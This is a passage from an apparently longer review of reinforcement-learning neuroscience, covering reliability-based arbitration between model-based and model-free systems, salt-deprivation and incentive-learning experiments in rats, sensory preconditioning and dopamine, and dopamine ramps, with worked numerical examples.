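Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, proposed that the shift follows the reliability of each system's predictions. Ding (2025), in *Core Reinforcement Learning Computations Underlying Distinct Behavioral Strategies*, sets out the formulas. For the model-free system, the agent keeps a running average Ω of the size of its reward prediction errors, ignoring their sign:

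new Ω = Ω + η(|δ| − Ω)

model-free reliability = (δmax − Ω) / δmax

δ is the latest reward prediction error, η is a learning rate for the average, and δmax is the largest error the agent has experienced. With δmax = 1, η = 0.2 and an initial average of 0.5, three trials might go as follows:

| Trial | Reward prediction error | Running average Ω | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
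| 1 | +0.8 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 3 | +0.1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

For the planner, the agent counts how many of its state prediction errors were negligible, meaning below some tolerance. The full formula divides the estimated probability of each kind of error by the variance of that estimate. With only two kinds, negligible and not, the variances are equal and cancel, which leaves:

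model-based reliability = (1 + number of negligible errors) / (2 + number of transitions)

If eight of the last ten errors were negligible, the reliability is 9/12 = 0.75. The two reliabilities set the rates at which control passes from planning to habit and back, so the weight changes gradually. The model also includes a bias towards habit, because planning takes more effort.

To test this, Lee and colleagues had people collect coloured tokens through two successive choices. In some periods every colour was worth money. In others only one was, and the valuable colour could change, which made reward prediction errors larger. The researchers also switched the transition odds between 90/10, which made state prediction errors smaller, and 50/50, which made them larger. As the model predicts, people planned more when only one colour was worth money and when transitions were predictable.

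Lee and colleagues found signals for each system's reliability, and for a comparison of the two, in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex. The more the model relied on planning, the weaker the coupling between these regions and areas that represent model-free values. Arbitration may therefore work by damping the model-free system when planning should take over. Brain scans alone can't show that a region controls the balance between the systems, but *Neurostimulation Reveals Context-Dependent Arbitration Between Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports more direct evidence. Excitatory and inhibitory electrical stimulation of the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which earlier work had linked to reliability, shifted the balance in opposite directions.

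Recent errors are an easily computed substitute for uncertainty, but they also reflect risk. In the earlier example of a fifty-fifty reward, even the correct estimate was off by 0.5 every time, so its reliability would never rise above 0.5 with a δmax of 1. The problem is worse for the planner. Suppose the tolerance is 0.2 and the planner knows the transition odds exactly. With 90/10 odds, nine common transitions and one rare one give a reliability of 10/12, or 0.83. With 50/50 odds, every error is 0.5, which exceeds the tolerance, so ten transitions give 1/12, or 0.08. Low reliability in this scheme can therefore mean that the world is unpredictable, even when the system has nothing left to learn.

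### Comparing cents with probabilities

A reward prediction error is an amount of reward, such as 40 cents, while a state prediction error is a difference in probability, so the two can't be compared directly. Daw, Niv and Dayan did not have this problem, because both of the variances they compared were for estimates of the same action's value. Lee and colleagues' model makes the reward errors comparable by dividing them by the largest one, but the result then depends on how large that error was.

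Suppose the planner's reliability is 0.75 and the model-free system's average reward prediction error is 40 cents. The model-free system's reliability is 0.6 if its largest error so far was one dollar, and 0.8 if it was two dollars. The planner therefore has the advantage in the first case and the model-free system in the second, even though neither system's current predictions are any better.

When the maximum changes with experience, a bad mistake can even raise a system's reliability. If the average error is 40 cents, the largest error so far is one dollar, and an unexpected ten-dollar prize arrives, the average rises to $2.32 with η = 0.2. But the maximum rises to ten dollars, so the model-free reliability goes up from 0.6 to 0.77 just after the system's worst prediction. A maximum fixed in advance would prevent this, but the choice of maximum would still affect which system the agent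 trusts.

The planner can also make reward prediction errors, which are in the same units as the model-free ones. Ding varied all three kinds of error in a version of the two-step task with 452 people. They planned more when model-free reward errors were large, when state errors were small, and when model-based reward errors were small. A second sample of 226 gave similar results. State errors had the weakest effect. Ding varied them by changing how predictable the last transition was without changing its expected value, and in the models fitted to people's choices, the resulting shift in weight was not quite significant (p = 0.067). If people judge a planner partly by how well it predicts reward, arbitration doesn't have to depend entirely on comparing errors measured in cents with errors measured in probabilities.

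Arbitration may not depend on prediction errors alone either. In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) propose that the brain tracks how much reward each system earns and subtracts a penalty for planning. This puts everything on one scale without comparing errors. It also fits an experiment they review, in which people who had to keep numbers in mind during the two-step task showed virtually no planning. Held and colleagues offer a similar interpretation of their finding that people learn when to plan.

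The reliability and cost-benefit accounts are hard to separate. Ding produced large model-free errors by changing the size of the rewards, but on a cost-benefit account, larger rewards can also make planning more worthwhile. Ding later looked for evidence of cost-benefit arbitration and found none. Difficulty does seem to matter, though. When Kim and colleagues raised the number of options at the second choice from two to four, people tended to plan more, but when the transitions were also unpredictable, they fell back on habit. Reliability alone does not explain why the number of options matters.

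### Simulated agents that use reliability

*A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* (Geerts, Chersi and colleagues, 2020) applies Lee and colleagues' scheme to simulated animals. Instead of a full planner, the agent has a successor representation, a table of how often each state is likely to follow each other state, with later visits counting for less. The agent multiplies this table by the reward in each state to get the values. It learns the table from errors in predicting future states, while a separate model-free system learns from reward prediction errors.

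On a track of five states with a reward at the end 80% of the time, the agent first explores at random, so its table is reliable before it has learned anything about reward. As its reward prediction errors shrink, the model-free system gains influence. The same process reproduces a finding from rats in a cross-shaped maze. The rats at first head for the place where they found food, but after long training they repeat the turn that used to take them there. Geerts and colleagues also gave the agent a bias towards the model-free system, which needs less computation, so reliability alone did not produce the switch.

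Engineers have also begun to use the scheme. Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, simulated a group of agents, such as drones, searching for a hidden target without satellite positioning. Each agent combines model-free values with values from simulated experience, and weights them by their reliability, which is based on reward and state prediction errors. A third component learns to approach or avoid places using radio cues. In the simulations, the combined agents learned faster and moved more safely than standard reinforcement learning agents.

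Shan and colleagues credit the radio cues with the faster learning and safer exploration, and credit arbitration with a smooth change from exploring to planning. This change is the reverse of the one in well-trained rats, probably because the agents start in an unknown area, where a planner has no accurate model. Geerts and colleagues' agent, by contrast, had already explored its track.

### A correct average of two wrong predictions

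Arbitration determines which system influences the choice, but not which system was wrong. Suppose an action leads directly to a reward, which the planner predicts will be 0.8 and the model-free system predicts will be 0.2. With equal weights, their combined prediction is 0.5. If the reward is 0.5, the combined prediction has zero error, but the planner's error is −0.3 and the model-free system's is +0.3.

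As in the earlier example, the average of the two predictions is correct, so the pooled error is zero and changes neither prediction. Separate errors, with a learning rate of 0.1, move the predictions from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.77 and 0.23 after one update, and eventually to 0.5.

When both systems learn from a pooled error, their mistakes stop cancelling once arbitration changes the weights. If the planner predicts 0.8, the model-free system predicts 0.2, and the planner's weight rises to 0.9, the combined prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The next reward of 0.5 then produces an error of −0.24, even though the reward has not changed. If the pooled error changes both predictions by the same amount, they settle at 0.56 and −0.04. The combined prediction is right again, but the model-free system now predicts a loss from an action that has always been rewarded. With separate errors,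 both systems would have reached 0.5, and the agent could have changed their weights without producing a new error.

Reliability-based arbitration also needs some form of separate error for each system, because a pooled error is the same for both and can't be used to tell which predicts better. An agent could use separate errors to judge the systems and a pooled error to train them, but this would cause problems when control passes from planning to habit. Suppose the planner has full control and correctly predicts a reward of 1, while the cached value is still 0. The pooled error is zero, so the planner blocks learning in the habit system, as the first cue blocks learning about the second in Kamin's experiment, and the cached value is still 0 when habit takes over.

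Rats that keep pressing a lever after extensive training suggest that one system can learn while another controls behaviour. The equations in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017) show that the hybrid model of the two-step task already allows for this.

### The error in the striatum follows the system in control

The brain may not keep these roles so separate. Guo, Böhmer and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction of Instrumental and Goal-Directed Learning Modulates Prediction Error Representations*, scanned people who were learning both which response to make to a stimulus, which is the basis of habit, and which outcome each response would bring, which a planner needs to know. Each kind of learning dominated people's choices at a different stage of the experiment, and the error signal in the ventral striatum depended on which one was dominant. Activity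 in the amygdala tracked the changing balance between them.

This suggests that the prediction subtracted in the ventral striatum doesn't always come from the same system. In the example where the planner predicts 0.8 and the model-free system predicts 0.2, a reward of 0.5 would give a signal of −0.3 with the planner in control and +0.3 with the model-free system in control. The striatum may receive a prediction that arbitration has already weighted, or each system may have its own error, with the signal mostly reflecting the error of the system in control. With the same weights, a scan would show the same signal in both cases, as it would have in the two-step study.

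People in Guo and colleagues' task learned both kinds of association at the same time, which suggests that each system learns from its own error. The system with less influence must have received some correction even when its error was not the prominent one in the striatum. That correction could have come from another brain region, or from a signal in the striatum too weak to stand out.

The change in the signal might also reflect what people were trying to learn more than it reflects control. *Dissociable Reward and Timing Signals in Human Midbrain and Ventral Striatum* (2011) cites studies in which the ventral striatum responded to whatever feature mattered for the task. When people had to learn the probability of a reward, for instance, activity there reflected whether a reward came but not how large it was. If the same happened here, the target would have changed along with the prediction.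 The target must have stayed the same for a change in the striatal error to be evidence that a different system's prediction is being subtracted.

In *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain*, Colas, Pauli and colleagues (2017) used high-resolution scans and a task designed to separate two reward prediction errors, one relative to the value of a situation and the other relative to the value of the action taken in it. They found both in the striatum, which suggests that one reward can produce different errors there at the same time. The finding doesn't show how the striatum treats a planner's predictions, because a model-free learner can compute either error.

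## Salt-deprived rats and other values revised before any new outcome

In the two-step task, an inferred value changes after the player sees a new payout, but a change in an animal's body can alter an outcome's value before the animal experiences that outcome again. Salt is an extreme case, because a very salty taste disgusts a healthy rat but attracts one that is short of sodium. A cue for salt can therefore have a negative cached value and a positive inferred value at the same time.

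### A lever that predicted a disgusting taste

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats in a cage where metal levers slid out of the walls. One lever appeared together with a sound, and then a tube released water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall, paired with a different sound, was followed by a sucrose solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats could neither cause nor prevent any of this, so the learning was Pavlovian rather than instrumental, in which the animal's own action brings the outcome.

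The rats soon approached and nibbled the sucrose lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain's signals of sodium shortage, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers again but released nothing into the rats' mouths. When the salt lever first came out, the rats went to it (p = 0.038) and within a few seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it (p = 0.008). They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sucrose lever did not change significantly, and they kept ignoring the third lever.

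Salt followed the lever again only after these trials. The rats then made 40 times as many of the licking movements that go with pleasant tastes as on any earlier day, and showed fewer than half as many signs of disgust. The lever did not become more attractive once the pleasant salt followed it. That night the rats drank about 21 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with under 3 ml in their normal state, which confirmed that the drugs had worked.

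Several days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the rats lost much of their attraction to the lever (p = 0.011). They had not tasted the strong solution since the day they liked it. They had drunk the weaker solution in between, though, so this second reversal is a less clean test than the first.

### Why a stored number could not have flipped

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that a cached value cannot change in this way. The salt lever's cached value sums up how the past squirts turned out, and all of them were disgusting. It is a single number with no record that the squirts were salty, so nothing in it indicates that a sodium shortage should raise this lever's value and not the sucrose lever's. To make that change, the brain needs a link from the lever to the taste of salt and a way to value that taste in the body's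 present state. Dayan and Berridge call this process model-based because they count a prediction of what the outcome will be as a simple model.

Suppose the lever has a cached value of −1 and, now that salt is desirable, an inferred value of +1. The table shows the error that each of two possible outcomes would produce from these values.

| What follows the lever | Target | Error relative to cached value | Error relative to inferred value |
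|---|---|---|---|
| A first taste of salt, now worth +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The inferred value went from −1 to +1 before any reward had arrived or failed to arrive, so no reward error could have caused the change. The cached value can change only after an outcome, unless the brain uses inferred values to train cached ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first taste of salt raises the cached value to −0.8, and it takes seven tastes to get above 0. Trials without salt can raise it no higher than 0, so they could make the rats indifferent to the lever but not attracted to it.

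The lever's sudden appearance also produces an error. If the rat expected nothing just before, the temporal-difference error is about −1 when the target uses the cached value and about +1 when it uses the inferred value. But the positive error depends on the revised value, so it can't explain the revision.

The rats' behaviour also limits how much weight a cached value can have had. If the inferred value of the lever is +1 with weight w, and the cached value is −1 with weight 1 − w, the combined value is 2w − 1, which is positive only if w is above 0.5. According to Dayan and Berridge, the salt lever became nearly as attractive as the sucrose lever, so if the rats still had a cached value of −1, it had little influence.

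### How simple the model could be

An earlier proposal, in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009), keeps the learned value and adjusts it for the state of the body, represented by a factor κ that equals 1 in the state the animal was trained in. One version adds log κ to the learned value of the coming outcome. To bring the salt lever from −1 to +1, log κ has to be 2. The same κ would raise the sucrose lever from +1 to +3 and the third lever from 0 to +2, but the rats' behaviour towards those levers hardly changed. Multiplying the learned value by κ also fails to fit the behaviour, because only a negative κ would make the salt lever attractive, and it would make the sucrose lever repulsive.

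Dayan and Berridge conclude that κ has to depend on which outcome the animal expects, so the formula already needs a model. The same applies to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* (2020), in which the body's state also adjusts learned values. An adjustment for sodium shortage has to change only the values that concern salt.

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) instead adds a measure of the body's needs to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, so that the reward from a salty taste depends on how much sodium the body lacks. This accounts for the rats' pleasure when the salt came back. But if the agent has no link from the lever to salt, the lever keeps its cached value of −1 until the agent tastes salt again.

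Storing a separate cached value for each state of the body would not explain why the lever became attractive either, because the rats had never seen the lever while short of sodium. Its value in that state would be missing or carried over from the normal state, where it was negative. A better objection is that the rats may have been slightly low on sodium at some earlier time, while eating slightly salty food, and learned then that saltiness is good in that state. The value of salt would then not have been entirely new. But the lever would still have to evoke saltiness before that value could make it attractive. The link from lever to salt is therefore better supported than the claim that the rats valued salt without any relevant experience.

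This kind of link is much simpler than planning in the two-step task. Dayan and Berridge cite an experiment by Wirsig and Grill in which rats without a neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, could still revise what they had learned about salt when they became salt-deprived.

The role of dopamine neurons is less clear. In 21 other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. When rats short of sodium saw the salt lever, Fos rose by more than 450% in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain with many dopamine neurons. Fos builds up too slowly to tie this activity to the moment the lever appeared, and the area also contains other kinds of neuron. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that dopamine neurons there respond differently to the taste of salt depending on the animal's sodium balance. But blocking dopamine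 receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum, did not affect salt appetite. Dopamine may matter more for attraction to a cue than for appetite for the salt itself.

### Rats that had to taste first

In other experiments, rats did not revise a value until they had consumed the outcome in the new state. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) reviews an experiment by Dickinson and Dawson, who trained hungry rats to work for a sugar solution and for food pellets, and then made them thirsty. A thirsty rat should prefer the solution. In a test that delivered neither outcome, the rats worked harder for the solution only if they had already consumed both outcomes while thirsty. Psychologists call this incentive learning.

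Lopez and colleagues looked for the same effect when thirst went down. They gave 32 rats a flavoured drink, half while thirsty and half after drinking their fill of water. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for that drink. Before the test, half of each group could drink as much water as they liked. The lever delivered nothing during the test.

| State when first given the drink | State at the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
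|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Sated | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Sated | 107% |
| Sated | Sated | 40% |

Sated rats pressed less only if they had tried the drink when sated (p < 0.05 for that group against the other three). Those that had tried it only when thirsty kept pressing for it.

In another experiment, 36 rats learned to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another. They had tried one drink when thirsty and the other when sated. When tested sated, they cut back on the action that had earned the drink they had tried when sated. The rats had earned both drinks in the same cage, so a general change in how they felt about the cage cannot explain the difference.

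When these rats later pressed the lever less, they were probably inferring the value of pressing from what the drink was worth when they were sated and their knowledge that the lever brought it. They had tried the drink when sated before they ever pressed the lever, so that experience could not have changed a cached value of pressing. It could only have taught them what the drink was worth in that state.

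An inferred value can also be out of date when it depends on an old value for the outcome. Suppose the drink is worth 1 to a thirsty rat and 0.2 to a sated one. A rat that has drunk it only when thirsty will still infer a value of 1 for the lever when sated. If it then presses the lever and drinks, the error is −0.8 relative to both the cached value and the inferred one. As in the two-step task, the planner's correction changes the value of every action that leads to the drink, while the model-free correction changes only the values of the actions just taken.

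Habit may still play some part. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995) confirmed that rats trained while hungry pressed less for food pellets when well fed only if they had already eaten the pellets in that state, but the size of this effect depended on how long they had trained.

### Why salt and drink may have given different results

Dayan and Berridge consider whether Pavlovian and instrumental predictions use different mechanisms. Drugs that block dopamine receptors reduce the pull of a Pavlovian cue but leave incentive learning intact, which suggests that the mechanisms differ.

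Another explanation draws on Daw, Niv and Dayan's work on uncertainty. A sated rat may infer the right value for the drink but be very unsure of it, because the situation is new. The cached value is more certain, so it controls lever pressing until the rat tastes the drink while sated. Pavlovian inferences may be more certain, since they don't depend on what an action will lead to. On this account, the rat's first drink when sated gives an error of 0 relative to the inferred value of 0.2, whereas the previous account gave −0.8. Both accounts predict the same amount of lever pressing before the taste, so the rat's behaviour up to that point can't show which is right.

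Timing may also explain why some values change before any new outcome and others do not. In Robinson and Berridge's experiment, the salt came directly after the lever cue. A rat working for food usually has to press a lever, walk to the tray and push open a flap. When Balleine changed how hungry rats were, they adjusted their visits through the flap at once, but adjusted their pressing only after eating the food in the new state. The brain may make one general prediction of value, which reaches far ahead but depends on experience. It may also make many narrow predictions of bodily events, such as a salty taste, which fade quickly with delay. Inborn circuits could then make an imminent taste of salt attractive whenever the body lacks sodium. A drink several steps away would not engage these circuits, so the rat would have to learn its value.

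This would also explain an odd result from Dickinson and colleagues. Rats short of sodium pressed a lever more if they had tasted salt in the cage, but it made no difference whether pressing the lever had produced the salt. The cage was present at every taste, while the lever press always came some seconds earlier. But because the Pavlovian cue was also the one closest to the outcome, these experiments make it hard to separate the effect of timing from that of the kind of learning.

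The type of need cannot fully explain why rats revalue salt before any new outcome, even though a salt shortage can kill an animal that has to learn by trial and error. Robinson and Berridge point out that rats in earlier work also failed to pursue actions that would have brought salt when they first became short of it. It is also hard to be sure that a value is new to an animal. When experimenters used a more dilute sugar solution, thirsty rats worked harder for it without having tasted it while thirsty, perhaps because it tasted like the water they had drunk all their lives.

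### A snack that people no longer wanted

People can show revised and unrevised responses to the same cue. Pool, Pauli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural substrates of parallel devaluation-sensitive and devaluation-insensitive Pavlovian learning in humans*, scanned 29 people who learned that certain images usually came before a video of a sweet or salty snack on the left or right of the screen. After each run, the participants ate the snacks they had earned. They then ate one of the two snacks until they found it less pleasant. In the following test, black patches hid the videos, so nobody could learn from seeing an image lead to the unwanted snack.

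The participants' pupils had widened more for images that signalled food, but they now responded less to images that signalled the unwanted snack (p < 0.001). Pool and colleagues found no such change in where participants looked while waiting (p = 0.071). The data were about four times as likely if eating the snack had no effect on gaze as if it had one (Bayes factor = 0.26).

The persistent gaze could come from a prediction of where the crisps will appear rather than from a cached value. Someone who is tired of crisps can still correctly expect to see them on the left. The state prediction error would then be zero, so their model of where things appear would not change.

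The brain scans also conflicted with the usual division. Pool and colleagues first found regions that tracked reward prediction errors during learning, then compared their activity for the wanted and unwanted snacks. If these errors trained only cached values, the change in a snack's value should not have affected that activity. Activity differed in a region covering parts of the ventral striatum and the nearby cingulate cortex (p = 0.016), although the evidence was modest. There was no clear difference in the midbrain or in regions that tracked state prediction errors.

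Unlike the rats with the salt lever, these people had tasted the snack in its new state, and they had felt full many times before. Their pupil responses are therefore evidence that a value can change before the image is paired with the snack again, but not that it can change before the person has any new experience of the snack.

Responses that persist after an outcome loses its value are generally ambiguous, because they could come from a cached value or from a poor inference. Dayan and Berridge suggest that long training may blur the expected outcome, so that a cue that once evoked a particular food comes to evoke only "tasty food". An animal that has gone off watermelon could then keep working for it because its model is too vague. This makes the two explanations harder to tell apart, but a vague model, unlike a cached value, can still respond to information about a whole category of food.

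### Dopamine neurons and a cue never paired with food

Sensory preconditioning separates the two kinds of value without changing the animal's bodily state. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016) first played 14 rats pairs of sounds, A followed by B and C followed by D, without food. Next they paired B with food and played D without it. Finally they played A and C alone. The rats spent more time at the food cup during A than during C, although neither sound had ever been paired with food.

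Standard temporal-difference learning gives A no value, because B was worth nothing when it followed A. Suppose B is now worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. A's inferred value is then 0.9, while its cached value is still 0. When A comes on unexpectedly, the error is 0 if the target uses the cached value and +0.9 if it uses the inferred value. The two estimators give different targets here, rather than different predictions as they did at the first taste of salt.

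During the final test, Sadacca and colleagues recorded 52 probable dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, identified by their firing pattern. These neurons fired more to A than to C (p < 0.001). The more a neuron's firing to B exceeded its firing to D, the more its firing to A tended to exceed its firing to C (r = 0.63), which suggests that the same cells respond to both kinds of value. Novelty can't explain the difference between A and C, since the rats had heard both equally often.

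However, the rats may not have made the inference when A was played. *Prediction Error*, a commentary by Doll and Daw (2016), describes three ways they could have connected A with food. A might have evoked B during the test, and B's cached value would then have produced the dopamine response. B might instead have evoked A during the food training, so that the food raised the value of both. Or the rats might have replayed the two sequences during rest and learned from the replay as they would from real events. In the second and third cases, A would already have had its own cached value by the time of the test, and the standard theory would need only a small addition.

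In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017) tested whether A had acquired a cached value. They report that rats will work to hear a sound that has one, even when the food it signals has become worthless to them. After the same training, 22 rats pressed a lever more to hear B than to hear D, but no more for A than for C. They later went to the food cup when A came on, so they had learned the connection. Another 15 rats had the food training before the sounds were paired, so B was already valuable when it followed A. These rats did work to hear A.

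These results count against a cached value for A, but they also make it less certain that A had an inferred value. Sharpe and colleagues note that inferred values can normally make animals work for a cue too. They suggest that the dopamine response may signal an error about information or sensory events rather than value. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) supports this possibility. In 14 rats, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens peaked when neutral sounds came on, before the rats had received any food in the task, and the peaks shrank as the sounds became familiar.

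A and C were equally unexpected, so a general response to unexpected sounds would not by itself distinguish them. The neurons must have received some information about what A led to. That information could have been the food's value or just that food was coming, and Sadacca and colleagues' recordings cannot separate the two. Sharpe and colleagues could have separated them by making the food unattractive and checking whether the dopamine response to A fell, since only a prediction about value should shrink.

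### Reading a label and wanting less

In philosophy, *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026), a set of slides for a symposium at the University of Massachusetts, drops the assumption that values have to be learned from reward. It treats reward signals as evidence about something else, basic value, which the mind tries to estimate and obtain. In the same way, light on the retina is evidence of how far away an object is, but the mind's estimate of distance isn't an estimate of the light. Other evidence can also change an estimate of value. For example, someone who wants a doughnut wants it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

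Suppose reading the label lowers the doughnut's value from 0.8 to 0.5. As with the salt lever, no reward error caused the change. But if the person eats the doughnut and its sweetness still gives a signal of 0.8, an ordinary learning rule computes an error of +0.3 and starts to raise the value again. For the revision to last, the person must treat the sweetness as misleading evidence and give it less weight. De Font-Reaulx compares this to discounting an optical illusion when you know its cause.

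The proposal therefore needs a mind that can tell good evidence of basic value from bad. De Font-Reaulx's appendix gives conditions under which the estimates become correct. A Bayesian agent needs a suitable model and evidence that does not systematically mislead it. Simple temporal-difference learning with a table of values reaches correct estimates if the reward signal is right on average about basic value at each step. If basic value is healthy eating and the signal is sweetness, learning settles on the wrong values. Basic value doesn't have to exist outside the mind, but the mind must treat it as a fixed target. De Font-Reaulx does not derive that target from reward signals.

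The salt experiment fits this view if rats are born with the information that salt is valuable when sodium is low. It fits the two-system view equally well, because an inferred value can change while a cached one stays the same. The doughnut example is also ambiguous, since reading the label might lower the person's only value for the doughnut, or it might lower an inferred value that then outweighs an unchanged cached one. The two views make different predictions for a person who is too distracted to think about calories. The doughnut should remain less tempting if the label lowered a single stored value, whereas the old desire should return, even before the person eats another doughnut, if a separate cached value survived.

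## Dopamine that rises on the way to an expected reward

As a rat runs through a familiar maze towards a reward, dopamine in its striatum rises steadily until the rat is nearly there. Howe and colleagues reported this rise, now called a dopamine ramp, in 2013, and found that it persisted after extensive training. A trained rat expects the reward, so the ramp is hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine signals a reward prediction error. As Lloyd and Dayan (2015) explain in *Tamping Ramping*, earlier stimuli reliably predict the rise, and a temporal-difference error should disappear once it can be predicted.

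If a track ends in a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9 per step, a place worth 0.81 comes just before a place worth 0.9. When the rat steps from the first to the second, the target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which equals the prediction, so the error is 0. The same is true of every step on the track. Value rises towards the goal, but discounting exactly cancels the rise, so dopamine should stay flat.

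### Inferred values in the target only

The calculation assumes that one system supplies both the target and the prediction. Priestley and Akam (2026), in *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, propose that the brain uses a planner's inferred values to train cached ones, which is the exception that the salt-lever experiment left open. In their model, the target contains a mix of both values for the next state, while the prediction is the cached value alone:

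mix(s′) = k × inferred value of s′ + (1 − k) × cached value of s′

δ = r + γ × mix(s′) − cached value of s

The weight k sets the planner's share of the mix. Priestley and Akam reason that the error exists to correct the cached value, so it should subtract that value. The target should be the best available estimate of future reward, and early in training the planner's estimate is often better than the cached one.

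Suppose a rat has run the track only a few times. Its planner already has the correct values, 0.81 here and 0.9 at the next place, but the cached values are still 0.2 and 0.3. No reward arrives on this step. With k at 0.5, the mix for the next place is 0.6.

| Target uses | Prediction subtracted | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred value | Inferred value | 0.81 − 0.81 = 0 |
| Cached value | Cached value | 0.27 − 0.20 = 0.07 |
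| Mix | Cached value | 0.54 − 0.20 = 0.34 |
| Mix | Mix | 0.54 − 0.505 = 0.035 |

The planner fully predicts the step, yet Priestley and Akam's model gives a large error of 0.34. The ordinary temporal-difference error accounts for 0.07 of this. The other 0.27 is the gap of 0.6 between the inferred and cached values of the next place, multiplied by k and the discount factor.

The gap between the inferred and cached values produces the ramp. At the start of training, when all cached values are near 0, the error rises from about 0.17 at ten steps from the goal to 0.30 at five and 0.41 at two, because the inferred values rise towards the goal. As the cached values approach the inferred ones, the ramp flattens. The rat's behaviour can look expert long before then, because the planner can guide it.

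Priestley and Akam suggest that k should follow the reliability of each system, as in the models of arbitration, but they leave open how the brain sets it. They keep k at 0.5 in their simulations. In the example, the error is 0.07 + 0.54k, so any k above 0 adds to the ordinary error, but the size of the ramp depends heavily on k, which nobody has measured.

### Why subtracting the mix slows learning

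Using the mix on both sides would slow the cached system's learning, even though the mix is the agent's best estimate of both the present place and the next. Averaging the values also averages the errors, as in the two-step task, so half the planner's error of 0 plus half the cached system's error of 0.07 gives 0.035. The planner's error is 0 because its values for neighbouring places already agree with each other. The cached values then learn as they would without a planner at half the learning rate. With k at 0.9 they would learn at a tenth of the full rate, and with k at 1 they would not learn at all on this step, for the same reason that a planner in full control could block learning in the habit system.

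Priestley and Akam compared three agents on a simulated track of 10 states with a reward of 1 at the end. Each agent ran 5,000 trials and always went straight to the goal, so the agents differed only in how they learned values. The learning rate was 0.01 for cached values and 0.5 for the planner's estimate of the reward. The planner was given all the distances in advance and had to learn only the size of the reward, which takes about five trials at a rate of 0.5.

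The cached values approached the true ones fastest with the mix in the target only, followed by ordinary temporal-difference learning. The agent with the mix on both sides was the slowest, so its planner made learning slower than having no planner, as expected from the halved error. It also produced no ramps.

Priestley and Akam call their design normative because it learns fastest when the inferred values are accurate. If they aren't, the design can make a correct cached value wrong. Suppose both cached values are correct, at 0.81 and 0.9, but the planner wrongly values the next place at 1.5. The target is then 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and the cached value of the present place starts to rise above 0.81. In one of the three reviews of *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control* published by *eLife*, the reviewer also notes that the design is only normative for a brain that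 already keeps a separate cached system and whose planner learns much faster.

### Ramps that fade and return

The clearest support for a gap that closes comes from Guru and colleagues, who trained mice to run between a large reward at one end of a straight track and a small one at the other. Dopamine ramps appeared after the mice first encountered the rewards, then faded over many sessions, much more slowly than the mice's behaviour settled. The ramps returned when the experimenters swapped the two rewards.

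Priestley and Akam reproduced this sequence in a simulation with 18 sessions of 100 trials, swapping the rewards in session 17. There was no ramp on the first run, because the planner had no information about the reward yet. The ramp grew quickly over the next few runs, then shrank as the cached values caught up.

The formula also implies that the swap should produce opposite slopes at the two ends. Where the reward has grown, the inferred values exceed the cached ones, so the error should ramp up. Where it has shrunk, the cached values are too high, so the error should be negative and become more so as the mouse gets closer. Finding both slopes would be stronger evidence than a general return of ramps.

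Some ramps stay strong however long the animals train, as they did in mice that had to run a fixed distance on a wheel with no changing scenery to mark their progress. The model might explain this if the cached system doesn't distinguish between moments on the wheel. It would then hold a single value for the whole run, while the planner tracked the distance covered. Errors would be negative early in the run and positive late in it, averaging zero, so the expected update would be zero and the ramp would persist. But that is an extra assumption, and one reviewer complained that readers may be left confused about whether ramps persist.

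### The same reward by another route

If ramps depend on inferred values, new information about a reward should change the ramps throughout the environment at once, including on paths the animal did not take. *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (Krausz, Comrie and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 10 rats in a triangular maze with a reward port at each corner. Movable barriers determined the paths between the ports. Each port delivered reward with its own probability, and every 50 to 70 trials the experimenters either changed the probabilities or moved a barrier.

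Dopamine ramped up in nine of the rats. The ramp was stronger if the port ahead had given a reward on the rat's last visit than if it had not, and this difference extended along the whole path. The difference also appeared when the rat had taken another path to the port the last time. In the parts of the maze that the two paths did not share, the effect of the last outcome was still significant (p = 0.019) after Krausz and colleagues controlled for the outcomes of earlier visits. A cached value could not have changed in those parts, because the rat had not passed through them on the rewarded run.

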